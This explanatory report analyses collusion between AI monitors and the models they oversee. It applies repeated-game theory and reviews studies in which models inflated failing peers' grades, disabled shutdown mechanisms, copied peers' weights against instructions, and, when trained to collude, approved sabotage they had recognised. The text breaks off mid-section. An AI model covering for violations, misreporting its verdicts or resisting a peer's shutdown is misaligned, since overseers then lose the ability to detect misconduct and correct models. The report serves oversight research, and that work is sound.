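# Collusion between AI monitors and the models they monitor under imperfect observation

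## What is collusion between an AI monitor and the model it watches?

Collusion between an AI monitor and the model it watches is an arrangement in which the monitor recognises that the other model has broken a rule and still reports the work as acceptable. It matters because AI companies now have one model review much of the work of another. The problem is older than AI. Inspectors can take bribes, and firms that should compete can agree to keep prices high. Economists have long analysed such bargains with the theory of repeated games, which describes when two parties will keep an agreement without an enforceable contract.

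### The agent, the monitor and the overseer

The agent is the AI model that does the work. The monitor is the AI model that reviews this work and reports on it. The overseer is the people or organisation that sets the rules, rewards and checks for both models.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how these roles fit together at the leading AI companies. An agent writes code or helps to train a new model. A monitor then reads the transcript, the record of what the agent did, and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers examine the flagged cases, judge whether they are concerning and choose a response. This is called "offline monitoring" because it happens after the agent has acted. Some monitors act earlier, such as Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether a coding agent's next action may go ahead. *From Research to Product* describes Apollo Research's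 attempts to break that system.

AI monitors, often built from the developers' own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents working inside AI companies, according to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026). *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that outside organisations and governments use them too. Anthropic reported in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that Claude Opus 4.6, another of its frontier models, reviewed transcripts from most internal users.

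People read very little of this traffic. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, worked out the proportions from company disclosures. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. People therefore read about one transcript in a million, or fewer. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that monitors escalate between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of internal coding transcripts for review. These figures come from voluntary reports by the two companies, and GovAI knows of no others that have published anything about their offline monitoring.

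### Knowing cover

A monitor covers for a model when it recognises a violation but reports the work as acceptable. Recognising the violation distinguishes covering from the other reasons a monitor might pass bad work, but the overseer sees the same clean verdict in every case.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2 per cent. In one session, an agent updating a program's tests deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that the conversion was complete. Suppose a monitor reads this transcript and approves it.

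The monitor may simply have missed the deletion. Such errors are common, and collusion isn't needed to explain them. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on synthetic reasoning texts written by a model playing a misaligned character, the monitor flagged 72 per cent of them and missed the rest.

The two models may also share a blind spot. If similar training has taught both of them that deleting a failing test is routine cleanup, the agent will keep doing it and the monitor will keep approving it, which will look like collusion from outside. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), telling coordination from correlation is the fundamental difficulty in watching for collusion among AI systems. Investigators of a human cartel can look for records of meetings, but two models with similar architectures and training data may agree without any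 contact.

A lenient monitor notices the deletion but classes it as too minor to report, and would pass it from any agent. A colluding monitor passes the deletion even though it has classed it as something the overseer wants to know about. The line between the two is not perfectly sharp. A monitor that recognises every agent's violations and reports none of them is covering for those agents even if it expects nothing in return, since trading favours is only one possible motive.

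Evidence of collusion has to concern what the monitor recognised. An overseer can read the reasoning that the monitor wrote before its verdict. It can also show the same transcript to the same model in a setting where the answer has no consequences, or change the agent's name and see whether the verdict changes. Anthropic read its monitors' reasoning and concluded that they "do not fail to disclose information they notice". That conclusion depends on how faithful the written reasoning is, and Anthropic believes it is reasonably faithful.

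Distinguishing collusion from error and leniency matters because they have different remedies. A more capable monitor makes fewer honest errors, and clearer instructions can correct leniency. Neither fixes collusion, because a colluding monitor has already recognized the misbehavior and doesn't report it.

AI companies treat collusion as a real possibility but not an established fact. Anthropic raises the concern that scoring models might "systematically cooperate with Mythos Preview to hide evidence of coherent misalignment", but judges this unlikely. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the safeguards of a generic AI company from public documents. It includes collusion between monitor and agent as a recognised risk because both are frontier models with the same kind of architecture.

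### Who can see what

Observation is what one player learns about another's actions. Economists call this "monitoring", which can be confusing when one of the players is a monitor. Observation is imperfect for the overseer watching the two models, for the monitor watching the agent, and for each colluder watching the other.

The overseer mostly sees the monitor's verdicts. It can check them with an audit, which independently reviews a case the monitor has already judged, or with a planted test, in which the overseer inserts a violation to see whether the monitor reports it. GovAI finds the published results of such tests hard to interpret. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted transcripts, but not how often those transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which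 shows little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

If another AI model does the checking, people still have to decide whether to trust that model. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence, but its investigators still doubted whether the AI's account of the agents' actions was truthful.

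The monitor's own view also has gaps. Running the strongest monitors on everything is very costly, so developers often apply cheaper ones broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier work, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Coverage can still be wide. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that it monitors about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that developers do not disclose the share for internal agent activity as a whole. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents, but gives no percentage.

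How much a monitor can learn from a transcript depends on what the transcript includes. One of the two monitors in Anthropic's risk update saw the agent's output but not the request that prompted it. Many monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that current models produce before they act. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate this text as the most informative evidence now available to monitors, but they expect it to become less reliable. A monitor that sees only actions will catch plainly incriminating violations but may miss others. The record of actions can also be inaccurate. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that in the Hugging Face incident, the commands and outputs in the transcripts no longer matched what the agents had done. AISI's *Technical primer*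 (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

The colluders' view of each other gets much less attention in writing on AI oversight, but the economics of collusion depends on it. An agent does not know whether the monitor covered for a violation that passed or simply missed it, or whether a violation that came to light was reported by the monitor or found by an audit. A party to a secret bargain has to judge from such evidence whether the other is keeping it.

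Economists sort these situations by who sees what. Under perfect observation, each player sees exactly what the other did. A public signal is a noisy indication of past actions that both players see, such as a shared log of cases that the overseer reopened. A private signal is a noisy indication that only one of them sees. Perfect observation comes first here because it is the simplest case and shows what sustains a deal without noise.

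### The mutual review game

In a hypothetical case, two AI models review each other's work over repeated rounds. In each round, both models have committed a violation, and each decides whether to report the other or cover for it without knowing the other's decision.

When the other model covers for it, a model gains b = 10. Covering has a cost, c, with two parts. The monitor gives up the reward it would have earned for reporting, r = 2. It also runs a risk: with probability q = 0.1 the overseer audits the case, finds the cover and imposes a penalty of F = 20, so the expected penalty is qF = 2. Together,

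c = r + qF = 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 4.

The payoff when both models report is the zero point. If both cover, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. If only one covers, it loses 4 and the other gets 10. The table gives model A's payoff first and model B's second.

| | B covers | B reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A covers** | 6, 6 | −4, 10 |
| **A reports** | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the two models play only once. If B covers, A gets 10 by reporting and 6 by covering. If B reports, A gets 0 by reporting and −4 by covering. Reporting is better by 4 in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both report.

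That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both models would be better off if they covered for each other, but mutual covering is not an equilibrium of the single round, because either model could raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by reporting. This is the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoners' failure to cooperate is usually presented as the bad outcome, but here the overseer wants the models to fail to cooperate.

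### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each can base their choices on what they learned of earlier ones. *Lectures 5—6* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) lists three requirements for outcomes that a single round could not support. The players must care enough about the future. They must have enough information for later rewards and punishments to depend on what each of them did. And the threats must be credible, meaning that a player would want to carry them out when the time came.

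The discount factor, δ, measures the first of these. It is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 9 now, and a payoff of 10 in the round after that counts as 8.1. A payoff of x in every round, starting now, is worth x + δx + δ²x + …, which adds up to x/(1 − δ). δ depends on patience, but it is also lower if the two models might never meet again after this round, because the next round then counts for less.

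The bargain can hold only if neither model knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would report in that round, because they would have no future cooperation to protect. They would then report in the round before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first round.

Both models might follow a trigger strategy, in which each covers for the other until it sees a bad signal, then stops, either for a time or permanently. Under perfect observation, the bad signal is the other model's report. In the harshest version, which economists call "grim trigger", a single report ends the covering permanently.

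A model that keeps the deal gets 6 in every round, worth 6/(1 − δ). A model that breaks it gets 10 now and 0 in every later round, because the other model never covers for it again. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, which means δ ≥ 0.4.

In general symbols, the condition is (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b. Multiplying out gives b − c ≥ b − δb, and hence

δ ≥ c/b.

The condition can be written as δb ≥ c, which means that the value today of being covered for next time must be at least as large as what a party gives up by covering now. With δ = 0.3, keeping the deal is worth about 8.6 and breaking it is worth 10, so the deal fails. With δ = 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 60 and breaking it is still worth 10, so the deal holds.

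The threat is credible because once both models are reporting, neither gains by going back to covering alone. A model that reports in every round can never get less than 0, so 0 forever is the worst punishment the other model can inflict. No strategy can therefore sustain covering in every round when δ is below 0.4. Above that value, mutual covering is a collusive equilibrium, meaning that neither model gains by departing from it alone.

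It is far from the only equilibrium, though. The folk theorem shows, roughly, that players who are patient enough and observe one another well enough can sustain almost any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets more than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In the mutual review game, that guaranteed amount is 0. The models might cover in every round and average 6 each, or cover in half the rounds and average 3 each. Or A might always cover while B covers half the time, which gives A an average of 1 and B an average of 8. Both models reporting in every round remains an equilibrium at every δ.

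The theorem establishes only that collusion is possible. Wolitzky notes that analysts sometimes implicitly assume that players will coordinate on a cooperative equilibrium when one exists. That is a large assumption for two AI models, which would have to arrive at the same bargain, out of a great many, without openly discussing it where the overseer could read it.

### What the threshold can and cannot tell

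Real models may not have payoffs like these. Nobody has measured how much an AI model values having another model pass its work, or whether "value" is the right word for what drives the choice. The game also assumes that each player remembers past rounds. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, information does not automatically persist between a model's sessions, so a model may begin each review with no memory of the last. In most actual monitoring, the agent also does not review the monitor in return. The game fits best where copies of one model serve as both agents and monitors.

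The figure of 0.4 therefore illustrates how each factor affects the threshold and is not an estimate. A larger benefit b lowers the threshold and makes the deal easier to keep. A larger reward for reporting, more frequent audits or a heavier penalty all raise c, and the threshold with it. If the overseer audits three cases in ten instead of one, c rises from 4 to 8 and the deal needs δ ≥ 0.8. At four in ten, c equals b, and no δ below 1 is enough. These calculations hold b fixed. In practice, an audit that exposes the cover would also expose the violation, so more frequent audits would shrink b and the deal would fail at a lower audit rate. One audit in ten is far more than the one transcript in a million that people at Anthropic read. With q close to zero and no other check in its place, c is little more than the forgone reward of 2, and the threshold drops to about 0.2.

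## Why would a monitor cover for the model it watches?

The threshold δ ≥ c/b applies to a monitor that covers because it expects the other model to cover for it later. Even without later rounds, a monitor might cover because it is pursuing the same outcome as the agent, gains directly from a clean verdict, or reasons that a copy of itself will do whatever it does. These causes depend on different conditions, and a remedy for one can leave another in place.

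### What each cause requires

A shared goal or disposition is enough for a monitor to cover for the model it watches, if the monitor can tell that a report would interfere with that goal or disposition. It might be an ambitious goal, such as weakening a company's safety research, or just a reluctance to get another model into trouble. The models don't have to communicate, and the monitor doesn't have to remember past rounds or get anything in return.

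The mutual review game can represent this with a weight, w, that a monitor gives to the other model's gain relative to its own. Covering lowers the monitor's payoff by c = 4 and raises the other model's by b = 10, which the monitor values at 10w. The monitor covers whenever 10w ≥ 4, or w ≥ 0.4. In general, the condition is w ≥ c/b, which is the threshold for the repeated game with w in place of δ. A monitor that meets this condition covers even in a single round, whatever the other model does.

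Like any bargain in a repeated game, a trade of favours works only if both models care about the future, each has some way to observe what the other did, and the threat to stop covering is credible.

A monitor may cover for an agent if it receives something of value that depends on its verdict. If cover is worth 10 to the agent and the monitor loses 4 by providing it, any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both better off in a single round, which is how economists model the bribery of a supervisor. It is less clear what an AI agent could offer a monitor than what a factory owner could offer an inspector, though computing resources or help with the monitor's own task are possible. The overseer can also create the payment by accident. If training penalises false alarms much more heavily than misses, a monitor may get more reward by passing work that it recognises as bad, even if the agent does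 nothing. An agent that promises to pay after the verdict, with nothing to enforce the promise, has no reason to keep its word unless the two will deal again, so this kind of payment depends on a continuing exchange of favours.

Copies of one model might cover for each other even if they will never interact again, offer each other no reward and don't care about each other. Suppose a model gains 10 when its copy covers for it and loses 4 when it covers for its copy. Model A believes that its copy, B, will make the same choice as A with probability p. If A covers, it expects 10p − 4. If A reports, B covers for it only when their choices differ, so A expects 10(1 − p). A therefore expects to do at least as well by covering as by reporting when p ≥ 0.7.

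This argument requires A to treat its own choice as evidence about B's. That step is invalid in standard game theory, because A's choice does not cause B's, and A gets 4 more by reporting, no matter what B does. Philosophers still dispute which way of reasoning is right, but an overseer only needs to know whether models treat their choices as evidence in this way. The argument also requires that each model be able to cover for the other. If the agent never reviews the monitor's work, the monitor gains nothing from having a copy that acts the same way, unless it cares what happens to copies in the agent's position, in which case the two already share a goal.

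### Why remedies for a bargain can miss a shared goal

Only the trade of favours depends on repetition and punishment, because the monitor gives something up now for a return that the other model can later withhold. An overseer can disrupt this trade by pairing models at random, so that the same two rarely meet again, or by erasing their memories between reviews. These measures push δ towards zero or leave the models unable to punish. They don't change w, so a monitor with w above 0.4 still covers for models it will never meet again.

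Audits and penalties raise c, which weakens every cause of covering to some extent. Three of the causes fail entirely once c exceeds b, which in the example takes audits of more than four cases in ten. Beyond that threshold, trading favours is no longer worthwhile, an agent will not offer more for cover than the 10 it is worth, and copy reasoning fails because p cannot exceed 1.

A shared goal has no such ceiling, since a monitor can put more weight on the agent's success than on its own reward. With w = 1.5, it covers until c reaches 15, and the overseer would have to audit about two cases in three to reach that value. Even then, the monitor stops covering only if the penalty affects its choices. Audits would still help against such a monitor, but mostly by catching the violation itself. To stop the covering, the overseer has to change the monitor's goal or use a monitor that doesn't share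 the agent's goal.

### Models that protect their peers

The best-known evidence for such a disposition is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper by computer scientists at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. It describes AI models that act to save another model from shutdown without being asked. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and three Chinese open-weight models: GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All eight protected their peers to some degree.

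The supplement to the team's follow-up paper, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the set-up. The model works for a fictional company, OpenBrain, and learns from company documents that doing its task properly may lead to another model, the "peer", being shut down or deleted. In some scenarios its job resembles a monitor's. It either grades the peer's finances from A to C, where the true figures call for a C, which triggers shutdown, or marks 20 of the peer's answers, where the true score is below the pass mark. In other scenarios, the model can change a setting that controls the shutdown, is told to shut the peer down itself, or is asked to move or delete files on a server that holds the peer's weights, the numbers that make up the model.

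A model that grades a weak peer too generously may just be bad at grading. The researchers therefore repeated the grading tasks with no mention of shutdown and subtracted this baseline rate of inflated scores. If a model inflated the score in 30 of 100 runs with the shutdown rule and 10 of 100 without it, its rate would be 20 per cent. The subtraction removes ordinary error and general leniency, a correction that an overseer who sees only the verdicts cannot make. The researchers also told the model in some runs that people would review its decisions and in others that nobody would.

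The model learned about its peer from a memory file that summarised 47 rounds of trust games between them. The file gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. The researchers chose games because games were unrelated to the assigned task, which made the model less likely to see the peer as relevant to its work.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that models inflated the scores of failing peers to keep them above the shutdown threshold. In some cases they did this only when they believed nobody was watching. Kahn gives rates only for more drastic acts. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7 per cent of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent. Neither figure measures how often a monitor would return a false verdict.

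In the grading cases, the models do look like they knowingly covered for their peers. Gemini 3 Flash weighed accurate scores against protecting its peer in its written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro invented technical reasons to mark wrong answers correct, and reasoned that this would lift its peer over the threshold. Other behaviour was more open. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to carry out tasks that would end a peer and called them unethical, which obstructs the overseer but hides nothing. In a run that the follow-up reproduces, Gemini 3.1 Pro saved its peer's weights against instructions, then told the user exactly what it had done and cited the pair's high trust score as the reason.

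A disposition to protect peers explains these results better than a bargain with them does. The scenarios offered the model no favour in return, and models protected even peers whose record showed mutual cooperation only about a tenth of the time. A model following a trigger strategy would have stopped protecting such a peer long before then. Models did protect trusted peers more, which looks like reciprocity.

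It is much less clear what the disposition is. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the team does not know why the models behave this way. Possible explanations include role-play, patterns in the training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, and a real motive to preserve other models. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from Song's research centre, calls peer-preservation a descriptive label and makes no claim about genuine intent. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. Google DeepMind found that models in earlier experiments schemed to preserve themselves largely because their prompts stressed the importance of a goal. Song said her team's prompts contained no such language. However, the team did tell the model to keep working until the task was complete and that it needed no permission, which may encourage initiative.

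### Humans get the same protection

Another team has since repeated the main experiments on five of the models. The effect went in the same direction in most scenarios, but its size was less consistent. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original results, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also retested Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up and could not reproduce their published values, possibly because Google had changed the model. The 99.7 per cent figure is therefore best read as a result for one model at one time.

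The replication also supports the view that models knowingly act against their instructions, at least for Kimi K2.5. It used a second model to classify the reasoning that Kimi K2.5 wrote before doing so. In 99 per cent of these transcripts, Kimi K2.5 noticed the conflict and gave a reason for going ahead anyway. The tendency to protect peers does not simply grow with capability. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family mostly protected peers less than smaller ones did, and extra reasoning raised the rate in Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it in GPT-5.2.

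The most informative test replaced the AI peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. Across the four models in this test, there was no significant difference between how much they protected the human and how much they protected the AI.

This null result badly weakens the explanation that AIs side with AIs. The original design could not have tested that explanation, because every peer was an AI. By default, the peer also shared the model's family name, so "Gemini Agent 1" judged "Gemini Agent 2". A general reluctance to write a report that gets a colleague removed fits both sets of results. Copy reasoning fits them poorly, since a human employee is not a copy of the model. Still, a small experiment can miss a moderate difference. With about 50 runs per condition, the sample size in the main replication, a 15-point gap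 could easily go undetected.

A monitor that shields anyone its report would harm is still covering for the model it watches, but the overseer needs a different remedy than if the cause were loyalty among AIs. If loyalty were the cause, a monitor from another developer, or one that did not know it was judging an AI, might behave better. If the cause is reluctance to do harm, the monitor's beliefs about the consequences of its verdict matter more, and the overseer could leave those consequences out of the monitor's instructions. The experiments also used an extreme consequence. In offline monitoring at AI companies, a flag only marks a transcript for possible further review, and nobody has shown that models cover to prevent that.

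### Monitors that researchers trained to collude

The cause of the behaviour in the peer-preservation experiments is unknown. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) installed the cause themselves. They wanted to know what happens after an overseer catches a monitor colluding on one kind of violation. Retraining the monitor on that violation should stop the collusion there, but the monitor may also be covering for other kinds of violation that nobody has found.

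The researchers started from two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They trained each on synthetic documents and conversations about a fictional assistant, ATLAS-9, which misbehaves in five ways when it works as an agent and covers for the same five when it works as a monitor:

- It gives wrong answers to anatomy questions, and as a monitor passes wrong answers that come from itself or an unnamed AI.
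- It plants backdoors in Python code, and passes backdoors in Python but not in other languages.
- It games the scoring rubric for a task, and passes such work when the context suggests that no human will check.
- It recommends options that undermine AI safety research, and passes these recommendations.
- It answers questions about distance in furlongs, and passes furlongs but flags other unusual units.

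The furlong rule has no bearing on safety. The researchers included it so that the behaviours would not share a subject.

The cover here comes from a shared disposition alone. Each review is independent, the submissions are fixed texts, and the monitor needs no signal from the agent and gets nothing in return. Some of the monitors' written reasoning shows that they cover knowingly. In one review, the monitor calls a recommendation sabotage, decides to cover for it because it concerns alignment research, and approves it.

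The sabotage cases also show that approvals alone can be a misleading sign of collusion. Before any special training, the two models approved 79 and 71 per cent of the sabotaged recommendations. But the items were difficult, and the models identified the sabotage in their reasoning before approving it in only 14 and 12 per cent of cases. After the collusion training, they did so in 94 and 100 per cent of cases. For this behaviour, the researchers therefore counted an approval as collusion only if the model had identified the sabotage in its reasoning.

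For the correction, they assumed that the overseer had caught the monitor covering only for gamed rubrics. They gathered 300 honest reviews of such work and retrained the monitor in four ways. Then they measured how often it still passed the other four kinds of violation, in prompt formats it had not seen in training. Before correction, it passed about 91 per cent of these violations. Three of the four methods reduced this to between 14 and 20 per cent, averaged over three training runs for each model.

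| Training method | Average cut in cover for the four uncaught behaviours | Caught behaviour flagged afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitate the honest reviews | 81% | 98–99% |
| Train one copy on honest and one on collusive reviews, then add the difference to the monitor's weights | 83% | 98–99% |
| Make collusive reviews less likely, while keeping honest reviews of clean work | 81% | 67–99% |
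| Prefer the honest review of each submission to the collusive one | 58% | 98–99% |

Any fine-tuning can disturb behaviour learned in earlier training, so the researchers also trained the monitors on 300 ordinary conversations unrelated to reviewing. Afterwards, cover for the uncaught behaviours was still 93 per cent in Qwen but had fallen to 56 per cent in Llama. Training on honest reviews clearly reduced cover more in both models, though in Llama a good part of the drop might have come from almost any further training.

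An overseer who tested only the caught behaviour would have learned very little about the hidden collusion. Three methods repaired the caught behaviour almost perfectly, but one of them removed far less of the hidden collusion than the other two. The remaining collusion was also uneven. After training on honest reviews, Qwen monitors still recognised and approved 42 per cent of the sabotaged recommendations. The overall rate of remaining collusion, 14 to 20 per cent, is close to the 18 and 25 per cent of sabotage that the original models missed without any collusion training. But approvals like Qwen's are not honest misses, because the monitors recognised the sabotage.

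The overseer may not need to catch misconduct before it can reduce the cover. Training only on honest reviews of clean work removed 78 per cent of the cover for uncaught behaviours. This suggests the training strengthened a general disposition to review honestly more than it removed a particular rule. Rivera and colleagues did not isolate how much the caught examples add. On medical questions, the Llama monitors that imitated honest reviews also became worse at flagging wrong answers from other people, with detection falling from 96 to about 60 per cent. Part of the narrower gap between how they treated themselves and others came from this drop.

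The main limit is that the researchers had taught the model to collude. All five behaviours belonged to one fictional character in one set of weights, so correcting one may have weakened something that all of them depended on. A goal that arose during ordinary training could be more deeply embedded, or the monitor's different kinds of cover could have separate origins. The researchers also did not test whether the correction removed the disposition or only suppressed it. Their results are good evidence that retraining can affect a shared disposition, which random pairing and erasing memories cannot do, but weak evidence about how widely its effects would spread in a monitor that nobody had taught to collude.

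### Leniency towards one's own work

If models favour their own output, an agent and a monitor built from the same model would already be disposed to favour each other's. Researchers have studied this bias mostly in AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores even after adjustment for quality. Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models from their own family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such family bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other work in which judges favoured models that merely behave like them.

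*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar pattern in medicine. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of outside judges did. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than one per cent of judgments, yet Qwen placed them higher than the rest of the panel did. The preference appeared even when authorship was hidden from the judges, so the researchers describe it as an affinity for a certain kind of output rather than self-recognition.

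Much of the favouritism in earlier experiments may be an artefact of the judge's uncertainty. A judge that gets a question wrong is often unsure which of two answers is right, and may pick its own by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the judges often chose that one too. Across reproductions of four earlier experiments, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured self-preference. Some self-preference remained in particular models. On one test, Gemma 2 9B's undeserved preference for its own answers fell from 43.5 to 22.9 per cent but was still substantial. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference on a coding benchmark after matching answers for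 how familiar the text was to the judge.

A model can rate work more highly because it is told the work is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate sets of story ingredients that models had picked from a fixed list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had picked them. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between sets. With labels, all ten judges rated a set higher when it was called "your own selection" than when it was attributed to another model, whether or not the label was true, by an average of about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

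More recent models may be less susceptible. Anthropic told several of its models that Claude had written a transcript, and measured how much this raised their ratings. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the shift was under 0.2 points out of 10 for Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and larger for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. This is mildly reassuring because Opus 4.6 is among the models that have reviewed Anthropic's internal transcripts.

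*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to actual monitoring. Ten models judged the safety or correctness of actions such as code changes, and only the way the action was presented varied. The monitor either read the action in a fresh conversation or rated it just after producing it. In one setting, monitors were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction planted in the files if they had just written that code themselves. Their ratings also became less informative. In a fresh conversation, monitors rated a working code change above a faulty one about 99 per cent of the time, but this fell to 89 per cent when the model wrote and rated the code in the same response.

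Telling a monitor that it had written the code barely changed its ratings, and the bias often vanished when a different model had produced the action. Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to human commitment, where people defend a decision because they have already made it. Longer hidden reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Moving the action into a fresh conversation did, and monitors normally see another agent's transcript that way.

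Almost none of this work tests whether a monitor knowingly covers for the model it watches. The judges were mostly rating quality, with no violation to hide, and the experiments did not establish that a judge recognised a fault before giving a generous score. The self-attribution results are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 after apparently making the leak itself. A colluding monitor could produce the same pattern. Khullar and colleagues attribute the gap to bias, and warn that failures resembling collusion may not be decisive evidence of scheming. An overseer can therefore learn that a monitor's verdict is unreliable by showing it the same transcript in two settings. To conclude that the monitor is covering, the overseer needs other evidence, such as reasoning that names the violation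 before approving it.

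## When can a deal last if both models see the same noisy record?

A monitor that trades favours with an agent needs to know whether the agent returns them, unlike a monitor that shares the agent's goal. The threshold of δ ≥ 0.4 rests on the assumption that each model sees exactly what the other did. Two models working inside a company would usually have much less information about each other's actions.

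Suppose the two models can see only a log that the overseer keeps. Each round adds one line, and that line is either clean or records that the overseer reopened a case. A report makes a reopening more likely, but the overseer doesn't follow up every report, and it reopens some cases for unrelated reasons. The log is a public signal because both models read the same line. The probability of a clean line is p when both models cover and p′ when one of them reports. In both examples used here, p′ = 0.5, but p is 0.9 in the "sharp" log and 0.6 in the "blurred" log.

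A model that lost exactly 4 in a round would know that the other had reported it, even without the log. Wolitzky avoids this problem by treating the entries in the payoff table as averages. Each player's actual payoff depends only on its own choice and the signal. With the sharp log, for example, a model that covered could receive 8.5 after a clean line and lose 16.5 after a reopening. That averages 6 if the other model covered and −4 if it reported, as in the table, but the model never learns for certain what the other did.

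### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Economists first worked through this problem for cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that have agreed to produce less to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce, but all of them see the market price, which drops if a member overproduces or if demand is weak. When the price falls below an agreed level, the firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then go back to the agreement.

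No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, and every firm knows it. When the price collapses, they all know that weak demand caused it, but they must start a price war anyway, because a firm that expected its rivals to tolerate a low price would overproduce and blame the market. Such price wars, which economists later looked for as evidence of real cartels, are part of how the agreement works and don't mean that it has failed.

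In the mutual review game, the harshest version of this is for both models to cover until the first reopening and then report each other permanently. Let V be the value of the deal at the start. Each model gets 6 now, and the deal survives into the next round with probability p, so V = 6 + δpV, which gives V = 6/(1 − δp). A model that reports gets 10 now, but the deal survives only with probability p′, so reporting is worth 10 + δp′V. Keeping the deal is at least as good when

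δ ≥ c/(pb − p′(b − c)) = 4/(10p − 6p′).

With the sharp log, the threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. If the log were perfect, with p = 1 and p′ = 0, the threshold would be 0.4 again. With the blurred log it is 4/3, and since δ can't exceed 1, the models can't sustain the deal however patient they are.

A deal that meets the threshold can still be worth much less than it would be under perfect observation. With the sharp log and δ = 0.9, it is worth 31.6 to each model instead of 60, because an innocent reopening ends it after ten rounds on average. The loss is greater for more patient models. The average payoff per round falls from about 3.2 at δ = 0.9 to 0.55 at δ = 0.99, because most of the future that a very patient model cares about comes after the breakdown.

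A temporary punishment like Green and Porter's does better. Suppose that after a reopening, the models report each other for three rounds, ignore the log during those rounds, and then start covering again. At δ = 0.9 this deal is worth 48.2, and a model that broke it would get 47.5. Two rounds of punishment would be too few to deter a break. Over the long run, the models spend about 3 rounds in every 13 reporting each other, even though neither ever breaks the deal. An overseer that saw those reports could easily mistake them for honest monitoring.

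### The cost of false alarms

Because the record is noisy, even the lightest punishment that deters reporting lowers the colluders' payoffs. A model gains 4 by reporting now, but doing so raises the chance of a reopening by p − p′ = 0.4. To deter reporting, a reopening must therefore reduce the model's future payoffs by at least 4/0.4 = 10. One round in ten leads to a reopening even when both models cover, so a loss of 10 per reopening lowers each model's payoff by 1 per round on average. The most each can get is therefore 6 − 1 = 5.

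Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, derived this kind of limit. In the notation of the review game, it is

(b − c) − c(1 − p)/(p − p′).

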